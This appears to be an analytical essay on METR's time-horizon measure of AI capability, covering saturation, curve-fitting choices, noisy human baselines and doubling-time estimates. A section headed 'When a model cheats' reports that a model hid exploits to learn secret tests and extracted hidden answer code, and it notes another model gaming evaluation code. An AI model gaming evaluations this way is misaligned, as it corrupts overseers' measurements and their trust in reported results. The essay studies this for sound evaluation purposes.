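A horizon is the point where a model goes from succeeding to failing, so the suite has to contain enough tasks that the model fails. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, describes this as bracketing a model between tasks it can solve and tasks it can't. The suite is saturated when a model starts to solve the hardest tasks as well, because the tasks then give a lower bound on its horizon but no upper bound.

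The success curve shows how quickly models become harder to tell apart as their horizons grow. Suppose all 31 of TH1.1's long tasks took people 12 hours and β, the steepness of the curve, were 1. A model with a 16-hour horizon would then complete about 18 of the 31. Models with horizons of 32, 64, 128 and 256 hours would complete about 23, 26, 28 and 30. The first doubling adds five completed tasks and the last adds only one or two, so two tasks with faulty scoring scripts would be enough to hide the last doubling.

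METR added long tasks to put this off, which worked for a few weeks. The top of Opus 4.5's interval fell from 4.4 times its estimated horizon with the old suite to 2.3 times with TH1.1. In February 2026, METR added Claude Opus 4.6, with an estimated horizon of about 12 hours and an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The top of that interval is 5.5 times the estimate, which is worse than Opus 4.5's ratio on the old suite. Lee quotes METR's David Rein stressing that the measurement is "extremely noisy."

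The human times are also least reliable in this range. METR has timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and has estimated the rest. In the original suite, it had timed people on 6 of 14 such tasks. The narrower intervals don't account for error in the human times.

In May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks. It gave the model's horizon as at least 16 hours, with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours, which lies entirely inside the interval for Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview may well be clearly better, since both models attempted the same tasks and share many of the measurement errors, but we can't tell from the two horizons by how much.

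They also don't help much with estimating the growth rate. Mythos Preview came about four months after Opus 4.5. If Opus 4.5's horizon is taken as exactly 320 minutes, a horizon of 8.5 hours for Mythos Preview implies a doubling roughly every six months, which is the old long-run trend, while a horizon of 55 hours implies a doubling roughly every five weeks. The measurement is consistent with both, so a forecaster can't tell from it whether progress has sped up. The UK AI Security Institute has reached a similar limit with its cybersecurity tasks.

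The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that models have exhausted the suite only at a 50% success rate. He argues that plenty of headroom is left at 80%, and more at 95%. He is right about 80%, but that headroom won't last long. In METR's data the 80% horizon is four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon, so a model with a 50% horizon of 16 hours has an 80% horizon of about three or four hours. The 80% horizon reaches 16 hours after another 2 to 2.6 doublings, which take nine to eleven months at 131 days each.

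Raising the success threshold to 95% or 99% doesn't solve the problem either. METR says that measuring a 99% horizon accurately would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and that the result would be much more sensitive to broken tasks. If one task in fifty has a faulty scoring script, no model can legitimately score 99%. Marcus also objects that a 50% success rate is a poor guide to whether anyone can rely on a model, and this objection applies equally to models that METR can still measure.

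Saturation may also affect which models appear on the chart. METR publishes a horizon once a model is public and it has an estimate it is confident in. After the May update, it listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 as recent models without one. METR says limited staff time is part of the reason. But a confident estimate is harder to get for a model near the limit of what the tasks can measure, so stronger models are probably more likely to be missing, and a trend line fitted to the rest may be too flat.

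### When a model cheats

With the next model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, cheating was a problem as well as saturation. METR (2026) tested Sol on the TH1.1 tasks in June and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run with the same scaffold. METR defines cheating as improving a score by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using a strategy that the task forbids. In one case, Sol hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to learn about the secret tests that would score its work. In another, it extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer.

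The horizon depends almost entirely on what METR does with those attempts.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Count as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

Changing the scoring rule moves the estimated time horizon from 11.3 to 270 hours, which is 4.6 doublings. At 131 days per doubling, that difference equals 20 months of AI progress. METR does not regard any of the three values as a robust measurement.

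Each rule measures something slightly different. Counting the attempts as failures gives the length of task that Sol completes properly with its default behavior. That probably understates its ability, because Sol might have solved some of those tasks honestly if no shortcut had been available. Counting them as successes credits Sol for finding holes in METR's tests, which is a real skill but a different one from completing the tasks. It also pushes the estimate far past the longest tasks in the suite, where the number is only an extrapolation from the fitted curve.

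Discarding the attempts in which Sol cheated assumes that it would otherwise have done about as well on them as on its other attempts at tasks of the same length. If Sol cheats mostly when it is stuck, discarding these attempts removes likely failures and makes the horizon too long. It also left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most at this level, which is why the interval extends to 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work.

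For a trend line, METR's standard rule is the most defensible of the three, mainly because METR has applied it to other models. But it keeps the series comparable only if models cheat at similar rates and METR catches them equally often. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that 11.3 hours puts Sol roughly level with Opus 4.6, which is months older, and below Mythos. Plotting that point would make progress appear to stall, though much of the difference might come from how Sol behaves.

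Missed cheating has the opposite effect, because it counts as success. METR uses language models, keyword searches and manual checks to find suspicious runs, which several people then review. If later models cheat more subtly, measured horizons will grow even if honest ability doesn't.

The problem also makes repeat measurements harder to compare. METR believes the prompts in the scaffold and the wording of a task affect how often a model cheats. Two groups could run Sol on the same tasks, score it by the same rule and still get quite different horizons because one set of instructions forbade a shortcut more clearly. A group that repeats the measurement should therefore publish the horizon under all three rules, along with the number of attempts each rule affects.

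Smith, in *GPT-5.4 Scores 13hrs on METR Test Only When Gaming Evaluation Code*, a partly AI-generated news item, reports that an OpenAI model earlier than Sol also had a longer horizon with its exploits counted, at 13 hours compared with 5.7 under the standard rule. That gap is 1.2 doublings, compared with 4.6 for Sol. Both gaps are larger than the difference between most successive models on the chart.

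METR had no usable horizon for Sol, so it judged the model using benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. It concluded that Sol was not far beyond the best existing models. This is a sensible way to assess one model's risks, but the conclusion can't be used to check the trend because it partly relies on that trend.

### What METR has turned to since

METR has since used other kinds of test. In its September 2026 evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) had ten working days of access and used five tasks to judge whether the model would dramatically accelerate AI research at Anthropic. One task was a low-budget version of the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, and another tested reasoning about conceptual arguments.

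METR has also used the speedrun to measure what it calls the expenditure horizon, which The Decoder describes in *METR introduces a new metric*. This is the budget at which a model and a person achieve the same improvement, with the model cheaper below it and the person cheaper above it. Each attempt is scored by how much it speeds up training, so there is no fixed list of tasks that models could finish.

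Six models, each with up to $10,000 per run, had expenditure horizons between $0 and $3,300. GPT-5 made no real progress, while Opus 4.8 cut the training time by about 1.5%. The comparison assumes that each 1% reduction costs about $2,500 in human work. METR based that figure on interviews with two contributors and estimates by an AI model, and calls it very uncertain. This measure avoids the ceiling but still has the problem of the human baseline. It also covers a single contest and is measured in dollars, so it can't extend a trend measured in hours across many tasks.

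In November 2026, METR used an index of benchmark scores to estimate how much Anthropic's progress had sped up, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

Kinniment and colleagues returned to the time horizon later that month in their update, which included longer tasks. According to Newsroom America's summary of a report in MIT Technology Review, some capabilities are still improving exponentially, but models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, a task that required judgment.

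Longer tasks make it possible to measure longer horizons, but they also make it unclear, as with GPT-4 in TH1.1, how much of a change in the results comes from the tasks. Changing the suite can by itself steepen or flatten the trend line, and the only way to measure that effect is to run the same models on both suites. Models like Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o3 and GPT-5 are the most useful for this because TH1.1 could still measure them well. If their horizons all shift by the same percentage, the old and new series show the same trend. If the weaker models' horizons fall and the stronger models' rise, as happened in January, part of any new acceleration comes from the change in tasks.

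## Reanalyses of each model's horizon

A model's horizon depends partly on how METR fits the success curve, so it can change even when the tasks and the model's runs stay the same. On 3 March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in that fit, which lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%. Alexander Barry, who explained the correction in a note for METR, then tested which other choices in the analysis affect the horizons.

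### The March 2026 correction

To fit a success curve, METR's code searches for the horizon h and steepness β that make the model's actual results most probable. Until March, it maximised a slightly different quantity:

C × (weighted log-likelihood) − β²

The log-likelihood measures how well a curve matches the model's successes and failures. Each task has a weight of 1/√n, where n is the number of tasks in its family, so 16 similar tasks count as much as four unrelated ones. The β² term regularizes the fit by penalizing steep curves. METR had set C to 10, and the penalty flattened every curve. The code now sets C to 100,000, so the penalty has no practical effect.

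Flattening a curve lengthens some horizons and shortens others. The curve still has to match the model's overall success rate, so it pivots around the middle of the data, which is usually not where the model succeeds half the time. If a strong model's curve stays fixed at 80% for three-hour tasks, lowering β from 1 to 0.9 lengthens its 50% horizon from 12 hours to 14. For a weak model whose curve stays fixed at 20% for eight-minute tasks, the same change shortens the 50% horizon from 2 minutes to 1.7.

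METR's penalty raised the 50% horizons of strong models and lowered those of weak ones, which made the trend line a little too steep. It also generally lowered the 80% horizons of both. A 20% error in one horizon is about a third of a doubling, or six weeks of progress at 131 days per doubling.

### How better scores can shorten a horizon

In one test, Barry changed all of Claude Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes to successes. Although the altered results were strictly better, the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The 80% horizon almost doubled, to just over two hours.

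The cause is the shape of the logistic curve, which predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, whereas real models occasionally fail a trivial task. One such failure lowers the log-likelihood by 6.9 if the curve puts the chance of success at 99.9%, but by only 3.9 if the curve puts it at 98%. A few failures on easy tasks are therefore enough to make a flatter curve the best fit. The suite has no tasks over 30 hours to constrain the curve at longer lengths, so the flatter curve reaches 50% at a much longer task length.

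Opus 4.6's actual 80% horizon is about 70 minutes, a tenth of its 50% horizon, while the usual ratio in METR's data is between a quarter and a sixth. A ratio of a tenth corresponds to a slope (β) of about 0.6, and a curve this flat predicts one failure in every 50 one-minute tasks. With the failures on short tasks removed, β rises to about 0.9 and the curve predicts one failure in every 330 one-minute tasks.

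Barry didn't propose the altered record as a correction, but it suggests that about three hours of Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon come from its mistakes on tasks that take people less than 15 minutes. Those mistakes are poor evidence about day-long work. Other models' 50% horizons hardly changed, probably because they are further from the limit of the suite.

Thomas Kwa had described the underlying weakness in his January note for METR (2026). A two-parameter curve can't fit its top and bottom separately, so a model that gets better at hard tasks can end up with a shorter 80% horizon. Kwa would prefer a spline (a flexible curve made of joined pieces) constrained so that success never rises with task length. METR stayed with the logistic curve partly because it is easy to understand and partly because the suite has too few tasks to estimate many more parameters.

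### Which curve predicts best

Barry fitted eleven alternatives. Two of them cap the chance of success just below 100%, so an occasional mistake matters less. Some use curves with thicker tails or minimise squared error, and others drop the formula and average the success rates of tasks of similar length. For Opus 4.6, the 50% horizons from reasonable methods differed by a factor of about 1.5 and the 80% horizons by a factor of 2. Most alternatives lowered the 50% horizons of recent models, by up to 35%.

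To compare the methods, Barry left out one task family at a time, fitted the curve to the rest, and checked how well it predicted the model's results on the missing family. Leaving out whole families matters because tasks within a family can be so similar that a model's result on one predicts its result on another.

The best predictions came from a logistic curve with the same β for every model. Barry had first tried pulling each model's β towards the average, and the predictions kept improving as he increased the pull. So METR's penalty was a reasonable idea, but it had the wrong target because it pulled β towards zero, where the curve is completely flat.

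With a common β, the method that predicts best, Barry's figures give Opus 4.6 a 50% horizon of about 8 hours 20 minutes. That is 30%, or about half a doubling, below the published value for the strongest model he tested. *Improving Curve Fitting for AI Capability Time Horizons*, a minor self-published analysis, instead recommends a free-form curve that only has to fall as tasks get longer, and reports that this reduced the squared prediction error on held-out data by 8% compared with a logistic curve. Barry also tried that kind of curve, and it did not beat the common β.

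A common β also makes the 80% horizon the same fraction of the 50% horizon for every model, so both must have the same doubling time. METR's 80% trend therefore adds little independent evidence about the doubling time. METR expects horizons at success rates above 80% to follow a similar trend, because the 50% and 80% trends are so alike. Barry's result makes that more plausible near 80%. At 99%, whether the trend is similar depends on the far end of the curve, where the logistic shape fits worst.

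Most of the information in a 50% horizon comes from how many tasks a model solves. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) estimated horizons on METR's tasks from overall success rates, without results for individual tasks. The estimates were usually within 25% of the originals and always within a factor of two. This is accurate enough to chart six years of progress, but too rough to compare two models released a few months apart.

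### Private tasks only

Choosing different tasks can change a horizon more than choosing a different curve. When Barry dropped the 34 public tasks, Opus 4.6's horizon fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. That difference equals about three months of progress if horizons double every 131 days.

Nearly all of the gap comes from the four RE-Bench problems on which Opus 4.5 had not already succeeded every time:

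| RE-Bench task | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| NanoGPT chat training | 0% | 100% |
| Code contests in Rust | 25% | 100% |
| Small scaling law | 25% | 86% |
| Fix embedding | 50% | 100% |

Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained Opus 4.6 on any of the suite's public tasks, and METR's simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised them. Barry notes that Opus 4.6 is unusually good at optimisation problems in general, and RE-Bench consists of such problems.

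If he is right, 7 and 12 hours are both valid horizons for the model, measured on suites with different amounts of optimisation work. A forecaster interested in programming in general has no strong reason to prefer either. Barry considers the choice of tasks the largest source of uncertainty in time horizons, often a factor of two in either direction. METR's confidence intervals include this uncertainty, but not the uncertainty from the choice of curve.

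### Noise in the human times

METR's fit treats the human time for each task as exact. Barry estimated how noisy these times are by comparing people who had completed the same task. He concluded that 80% of single attempts fall within about a factor of three of the task's true length. Averaging three successful attempts reduces the factor to about 1.8. For the researchers' estimates, which supply most of the times above eight hours, the factor is about four.

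Errors in the estimated task lengths bias the horizons of the strongest models upwards, even when they run in both directions, because the longest estimates are more likely to be too high than too low. Suppose several tasks actually take ten hours each, but their estimates range from 4 to 25 hours. The task labelled 25 hours ends up among the longest in the suite, and a model that completes it appears to have done 25 hours' work.

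Noise also lowers 80% horizons. Some tasks labeled as short are actually long, and the model's failures on them make it look unreliable on short tasks.

As a simple check, Barry capped human task times at eight hours. The 50% horizons of recent models fell by 10 to 15%, and some stayed above eight hours. A few greatly overestimated task times therefore can't explain the long horizons, although any horizon above eight hours in this test is extrapolated beyond the longest task time.

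He then used a method called SIMEX, short for "simulate and extrapolate". Nobody can remove the noise from the human times, but anyone can add more and see what happens. SIMEX has three steps:

1. Add random errors to the human times, at several multiples of the noise already in them, and refit the curve. Barry made 200 noisy datasets at each level.
2. Fit a relation between the amount of added noise and the horizon.
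3. Follow that relation backwards, past the real data, to the point where the total noise would be zero.

For Opus 4.6, adding as much noise as the data already contain multiplies the fitted horizon by about 1.56. Removing the existing noise should divide the horizon by the same factor, reducing it from 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes.

This number is very uncertain. When Barry added that much noise, the effect in individual datasets ranged from no change to a 150% increase. Inverting that range gives a reduction of 0 to 60%. The method also assumes that the relation holds in a region where there are no data. Barry's rough conclusion is that correcting for noise could shorten the 50% horizons of frontier models by about 30% and should perhaps lengthen 80% horizons by about 20%. For models before Opus 4.5, the correction to the 50% horizon is small.

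These corrections overlap, so adding them up would overstate their combined effect. Noise lengthens Opus 4.6's horizon largely by flattening its curve, and a common β prevents most of that flattening. SIMEX lowers the common-β horizon by only 6%, to 7 hours 51 minutes. After the noise correction, four curves give horizons between 6 hours 49 minutes and 7 hours 51 minutes with all tasks, and between 5 hours 9 minutes and 5 hours 36 minutes with only the private tasks.

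Barry points out that reasonable choices generally give estimates inside METR's confidence interval, which for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. This is only partly reassuring, because if the estimate is too high for a reason other than which tasks were sampled, the whole interval should move down with it, and 66 hours becomes much harder to believe.

At least one correction raises the estimates. Barry did not account for people who failed a task, and when ErnestScribbler did, horizons rose by 28 to 47%. Applying that increase to the noise-corrected 7 hours 38 minutes gives 10 to 11 hours, fairly close to METR's original 12. Multiplying results from two separate analyses is crude, but it shows why the 7-hour figure is not a settled replacement for METR's estimate.

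The noise correction also lowers the growth rate, because it shortens the horizons of only the newest models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon is 60 minutes, so the newer model's uncorrected horizon of 12 hours represents 3.6 doublings. The corrected horizon of 7 hours 38 minutes represents 2.9 doublings, about a fifth fewer.

### Does difficulty rise steadily with human time?

All of Barry's logistic fits assume that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. In October 2026, Nguyen and Fithian, two statisticians at UC Berkeley, dropped that assumption. They used METR's results for 26 models, up to Claude Mythos, and fitted

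log(p/(1 − p)) = α − β f(log₂ t)

Here α is a model's ability and β is the same for every model. The function f converts human time to difficulty, and METR in effect assumes it is a straight line. Nguyen and Fithian instead used a spline that can bend but never decrease. Barry had tried splines without success, but he fitted a separate one to each model. Nguyen and Fithian fitted one f to all 26 models, so they had far more data to determine its shape.

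They also built a fuller version based on item response theory. Each task has its own difficulty, scattered around the value that f predicts from its human time, and tasks in the same family share part of that scatter. This version also accounts for the fact that repeated attempts at one task tend to end the same way.

To test the two versions, they split the 79 task families into five groups and predicted each group from the other four. They scored the predictions in 12 ways. Barry's common-β curve had beaten METR's original method on 11 of the 12, and both new versions beat Barry's curve on all 12. Most of the gain came from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, in the middle of METR's chart. For most individual models, the improvement was too uncertain to distinguish from zero, and for the strongest models, such as Opus 4.6, the three curves were nearly the same.

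The fitted f is close to a straight line except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it is nearly flat. On average, then, a task that takes a person 30 minutes is hardly more difficult for AI than one that takes 2 minutes. This may be because people spend much of their time on these tasks reading instructions, which adds minutes without making the task harder for a model.

On a flat stretch of f, a small gain in ability produces a large jump in the horizon. If f rose at a quarter of its usual rate there, the gain that normally doubles a horizon would multiply it by 16, from 2 minutes to 32, for example. So a jump from 3 to 30 minutes reflects a much smaller gain in ability than a jump from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though the two look the same on a log scale. Some of the new horizons in this range fall outside METR's original 95% intervals.

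The flat stretch is also a problem for work that predicts human time from difficulty. *BRIDGE* (2026) estimates a task's difficulty from AI models' results, then uses a straight line fitted to METR's tasks to predict how long the task takes people. If Nguyen and Fithian are right, a difficulty on the flat stretch could correspond to almost any human time from 2 to 30 minutes.

#### METR's chart as a chart of ability

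Nguyen and Fithian then plotted each model's ability, α, instead of its horizon. Ability has no natural unit, so they chose the scale and starting point that best matched METR's chart. The two sets of points almost coincide, with an R² of 0.996. Ability matches METR's horizons better than Nguyen and Fithian's own horizons do. METR's method can only fit a straight line through the flat stretch, so the resulting "horizon" reflects a model's performance across the whole suite.

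This supports reading METR's chart as a record of how fast models have improved on these tasks. The order of the models and the relative size of the steps between them still hold without the straight-line assumption, so the steady climb is less likely to be an artefact of equating difficulty with log human time. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential growth either, and none of their fits use the models' release dates.

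The match can't confirm the level of the horizons, because Nguyen and Fithian chose the scale to fit METR's numbers. It isn't independent evidence of growth either, because both sets of points come from the same attempts at the same tasks. For a model in the 2-to-30-minute range, METR's number may not fit the definition of a horizon, which is the human time at which the model succeeds half the time. Nguyen and Fithian also assume, without testing, that the tasks represent real work and that METR measured the human times well.

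The main concern for long-range forecasts is the shape of f beyond 30 hours, where METR has no tasks. Between 30 hours and a working month, f could have another flat stretch, which models would cross quickly, or a steep one, which would take them years. An extrapolation to 167 hours assumes that neither exists, and the R² of 0.996 is not evidence for or against that assumption.

### Constant failure rates and the Weibull curve

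The logistic curve describes how success falls with task length but doesn't explain why. Toby Ord proposed a simple explanation in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*. Suppose a model has the same chance of making a fatal mistake in every minute of human time a task contains. Its success rate then decays like a radioactive substance, and its 50% horizon h is its half-life:

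p = 2^(−t/h)

If long tasks were chains of small steps and a failure at any step ruined the whole task, doubling a task's length would square the chance of success. A model with a 50% chance of completing a one-day task would have a 25% chance of completing a two-day task.

The formula has one parameter, where METR's has two, so it makes the testable prediction that the 80% horizon should be ln 0.8/ln 0.5, or 0.32, times the 50% horizon. METR's original estimates for Claude 3.7 Sonnet were 15 minutes for the 80% horizon and 59 minutes for the 50% horizon, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considered close enough given the noise. He also fitted exponential curves to METR's data for six models, judged that they fit about as well overall as METR's logistic curves, and called for a formal comparison.

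Gus Hamilton carried one out, using a Weibull curve, which adds one parameter to Ord's:

p = 2^(−(t/h)^k)

If k = 1, this is Ord's formula, which has a constant failure rate. If k is below 1, the failure rate declines as the task goes on. Hamilton found k significantly below 1 for every model. The values cluster around 0.6 and have changed little over the years, so models have progressed by failing less often throughout a task. In February 2026, Ord accepted the result in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* and dropped the assumption of a constant rate.

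The three curves can agree on the 50% horizon and disagree badly elsewhere. For a model with a 50% horizon of one hour, they give:

| Curve | 80% horizon | 99% horizon | Chance of success on an 8-hour task |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| METR's logistic, β = 1 | 15 minutes | 36 seconds | 11% |
| Constant failure rate | 19 minutes | 52 seconds | 0.4% |
| Weibull, k = 0.6 | 9 minutes | 3 seconds | 9% |

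METR's data are evidence against the constant rate but don't show whether the logistic or the Weibull curve is better. Hamilton found that the logistic curve fitted slightly better, and in Barry's test on held-out families the two did about equally well. Ord slightly favours the Weibull curve because he finds it more plausible in advance. He puts its 99% horizon at a twentieth of the logistic one (the ratio depends on the fitted values, and is about a twelfth in the table) and concludes that 99% horizons are deeply uncertain. Even 80% horizons are disputed. Jonas Moss, in a reanalysis mainly about the growth rate, claims that METR's are off by an order of magnitude.

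The choice of curve matters much less at 50%. Barry's figures give Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 11 hours 10 minutes with a Weibull curve, compared with 12 hours. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) found that, for mathematical puzzles that people usually solve by programming, exponential decay and METR's logistic curve ranked the models almost identically and gave horizons of the same order of magnitude.

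The reason a model's failure rate declines cannot be inferred from k alone. The model may recover from errors or settle into a task, but a mix of easy and hard tasks can also produce the decline. If a model always solves some tasks of a given length and never solves others, as GPT-5 does near its horizon, the average curve falls more slowly than any constant failure rate predicts.

The same caution applies to Hamilton's estimate of k for people, which is about 0.37. Ord takes this as a sign of an important gap between people and AI on long tasks. But METR's baseliners sometimes failed because they were bored or had moved on to another task. Failures that have little to do with a task's length flatten the curve and lower k, so part of the gap may come from METR's pay scheme.

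### The choices compared

The percentages below are changes from METR's standard result, except in the first row, which compares it with the result before the correction.

| Choice | Effect on 50% horizons | Effect on 80% horizons |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Removing the penalty on steep curves | up to 20% lower for recent models | generally higher |
| Counting tasks under 15 minutes as solved | Opus 4.6 falls from 12 to 9 hours, others change little | almost doubles for Opus 4.6 |
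| Other success curves | up to 35% lower for recent models | up to 100% higher |
| The same β for every model | about 30% lower for Opus 4.6 | about a third higher for Opus 4.6 |
| Weibull curve | about 7% lower for Opus 4.6 | almost unchanged for Opus 4.6 |
| Private tasks only | 40% lower for Opus 4.6, mostly within 5–10% for others | lower for most recent models |
| Human times capped at 8 hours | 10–15% lower for recent models | small |
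| Correcting for noise in human times | about 30% lower at the frontier (possibly 0–60%) | about 20% higher (possibly 0–50%) |
| Counting failed human attempts | 28–47% higher | not reported |
| Letting difficulty bend with human time | large changes between 2 and 15 minutes, small for the strongest models | not reported |
| Dropping the SWAA tasks or the family weights | under 10% | under 10% |

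## Reanalyses of the growth rate, and how well it predicted later models

A doubling time comes from a line through many models, so refitting one model's success curve hardly changes it. Moving the start of the line changes it a lot. In January 2026 METR gave doubling times for three start dates:

| Line starts in | Doubling time | 95% interval | Growth per year | Horizon reaches a working month |
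| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2019 | 196 days | 162–223 days | 3.6-fold | July 2028 |
| 2023 | 131 days | 107–161 days | 6.9-fold | September 2027 |
| 2024 | 89 days | not given | 17-fold | February 2027 |

The last column uses each growth rate to extrapolate from Opus 4.5's time horizon of 320 minutes to one of 167 hours. The interval for 2019 comes from TH1 because METR never reran the oldest models on the revised suite.

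The rates differ because the horizon grew unevenly. It doubled every 222 days between GPT-2 (2 seconds) and the first GPT-4 (3.5 minutes, March 2023), but grew by only half a doubling over the next 14 months, to 5 minutes for GPT-4o (May 2024). It then doubled six times in the 560 days between GPT-4o and Opus 4.5, or once every 93 days. A trend line that starts in 2023 includes the slow 14 months, so it rises more slowly than one that starts in 2024, near the beginning of the faster growth.

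People who use these figures have chosen start dates for different reasons. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), which models how AI could speed up AI research, uses the 131-day doubling time because it covers the years since 2023, when people have applied frontier models to research. Using 196 days would cut its growth rate by a third. A frontier-lab researcher interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) said the trend is cleaner from 2024 on because it is hard to time people accurately on very short tasks.

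GPT-2's horizon is hard to trust because it is based on short tasks, but it has little effect on the long-run rate. In his January note for METR, Thomas Kwa says the slope is similar whether GPT-2's horizon is half a second or 3 seconds. Measured from GPT-2 to Opus 4.5 alone, the doubling time is 163 days with the half-second horizon and 196 days with the 3-second horizon.

GPT-4 is more of a problem because the case for a speed-up after 2023 depends on its 3.5-minute time horizon, and METR has few tasks around that length.

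### Why the recent trend is steeper

Progress may really have sped up. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1-preview, the first model trained at scale to reason at length before answering, and other companies soon released similar models. Other benchmarks also show a change at about that time. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which combines many benchmarks into one index, finds a break in April 2024, after which the index rose 1.95 times as fast. That is just short of the study's threshold for detecting an acceleration, which was a doubling in speed. The break comes five months before o1-preview, so reasoning models can't be the whole explanation unless the estimated date is slightly too early.

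A change in the task mix could produce the same pattern, as METR's revision of its suite showed. A consistent error in the lengths of the long tasks could also produce it, which is the possibility Tom Cunningham raised about 2025.

If the horizon had kept doubling every 196 days after GPT-4o, Opus 4.5 would have reached 36 minutes, but METR measured 320. For errors in the human times to explain the whole speed-up, the times near Opus 4.5's horizon would have to be about nine times too long relative to those near five minutes, which is hard to believe. A threefold error is easier to believe, and it would lengthen the doubling time between GPT-4o and Opus 4.5 from 93 to 127 days. METR could also have underestimated how long its long tasks take humans, in which case progress in 2025 was even faster than the chart shows.

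*BRIDGE*, which infers task lengths from the models' results, finds a doubling time of about six months. But it converts those lengths to minutes using METR's human times, so an error in how those times grow with difficulty would also affect its doubling time.

The third possibility is that there are too few models to tell. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* accepts that the trend is visible over several years but argues that the measurements are too noisy to show it over shorter periods. The post's example is Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which came out 15 months after GPT-4 and was plainly better, yet the intervals around their horizon estimates overlap substantially.

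METR's interval for the doubling time since 2023, 107 to 161 days, ends one day below the start of its interval for the long-run trend. This gap overstates the evidence for a speed-up, because METR's interval leaves out uncertainty from the choice of models. *The Customer Is the Builder* estimates the doubling time since 2023 at 129 days, with an interval of 102 to 154 days that covers only that uncertainty. If the two sources of error are independent, combining them gives an interval of roughly 95 to 175 days. That still excludes the long-run estimate of 196 days but comes fairly close to it, before allowing for any error in the human times.

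A speed-up since 2023 is therefore likely, but its size is much less certain. The 89-day figure is the least reliable of the three because it is based on the fewest models and its data start right after a slow period.

### Exponential or faster than exponential

If progress did speed up, it may have shifted once to a faster steady rate, or it may still be accelerating. On a log scale, the first case would look like a line with one kink, and the second like a curve that keeps bending upwards. The two cases give similar forecasts of next year's horizon but very different ones for the 2030s.

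Moss (2026), in *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, compared different shapes directly. Where METR estimates the horizons first and the trend afterwards, Jonas Moss fitted both at once, using a Bayesian version of item response theory. As in Nguyen and Fithian's fuller version, tasks of the same length vary in difficulty. Each model's ability follows a curve over time, with some random variation between models released on the same date. He used the TH1.1 data up to GPT-5.2, from December 2025, and tried four curves:

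| Curve for ability | What it means for horizons | One-month horizon | 125-year horizon |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear | exponential growth | September 2028 | July 2032 |
| Power law | slower or faster than exponential, depending on the fit | January 2028 | June 2030 |
| Quadratic | growth that keeps accelerating | November 2027 | December 2029 |
| Saturating | growth that levels off | almost never | almost never |

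The dates are the average forecasts for a 50% success rate. Moss's month is probably longer than METR's 167 working hours, since his linear date is a year later than METR's 131-day doubling time would give. He includes a 125-year horizon because some forecasters treat it as the point where AI can automate coding.

All four curves fitted about equally well. Their average squared error in predicting success, the Brier score, was 0.067 in every case, and their scores for predicting left-out results differed by at most about six points. Moss concludes that forecasters can't choose between the curves using the data, so the answer depends on their prior assumptions. He also tried a curve that reaches infinity on a particular date, but the data didn't constrain that date.

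I think the conclusion is right, but the left-out results are weak evidence for it. When one result is missing, the same model's many other results still show its ability, so the shape of the trend has little effect on the prediction. Hiding all of the newest models' results and predicting them from the older models would be a harder test.

Kwa replied to Moss that METR has data back to 2019, and guessed that a straight line or a slightly faster power law would fit the whole period best. Moss then added the older models. The scores became even closer, within about three points, but a visible kink appeared just before Claude 3.5 Sonnet that none of the smooth curves fit well. He didn't try the most obvious missing candidate, a line with a break, though he had earlier said he would like to. A single change of pace followed by steady growth would explain the kink without any further acceleration.

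With the linear curve, Moss gets a doubling time of 4.3 months (95% interval 3.7 to 5.1), or about 131 days. This matches METR's figure for the trend since 2023, even though Moss uses a quite different statistical method. However, he uses the same tasks, attempts and human times, and he warns that his intervals are too narrow because he treats the human times as exact.

A LessWrong post argues for a faster trend of tenfold growth a year. That is a doubling about every 110 days, which falls between METR's figures for trend lines starting in 2023 and 2024. The post treats METR's January update as confirmation of a speed-up, and points out that a broader capability index accelerated at about the same time. Its estimate nearly agrees with Moss's linear curve for the recent past, but its argument doesn't support a curve that keeps bending upwards. The author expects growth to slow in 2026 or 2027,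 when companies can no longer cheaply multiply the computing power they use for reinforcement learning, the training method behind reasoning models.

Kwa mentions an argument for faster-than-exponential growth that doesn't depend on the data. An AI system that could do anything a person can would have an infinite horizon, and an exponential never reaches infinity, so growth must eventually become faster than exponential. The argument doesn't establish when this would happen, and Kwa says there is little data on how strong the effect would be. In one well-known forecasting model, changing the assumed strength of the effect can move the arrival of automated coding from 2028 to 2050.

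### Moss's claim about 80% horizons

Moss also claims that METR's 80% horizons are about ten times too long. His argument starts from how much tasks of the same length vary in difficulty. In his fit, one standard deviation of difficulty is equivalent to a 4.7-fold change in length, so a ten-minute task can easily be as hard for a model as a typical 47-minute one.

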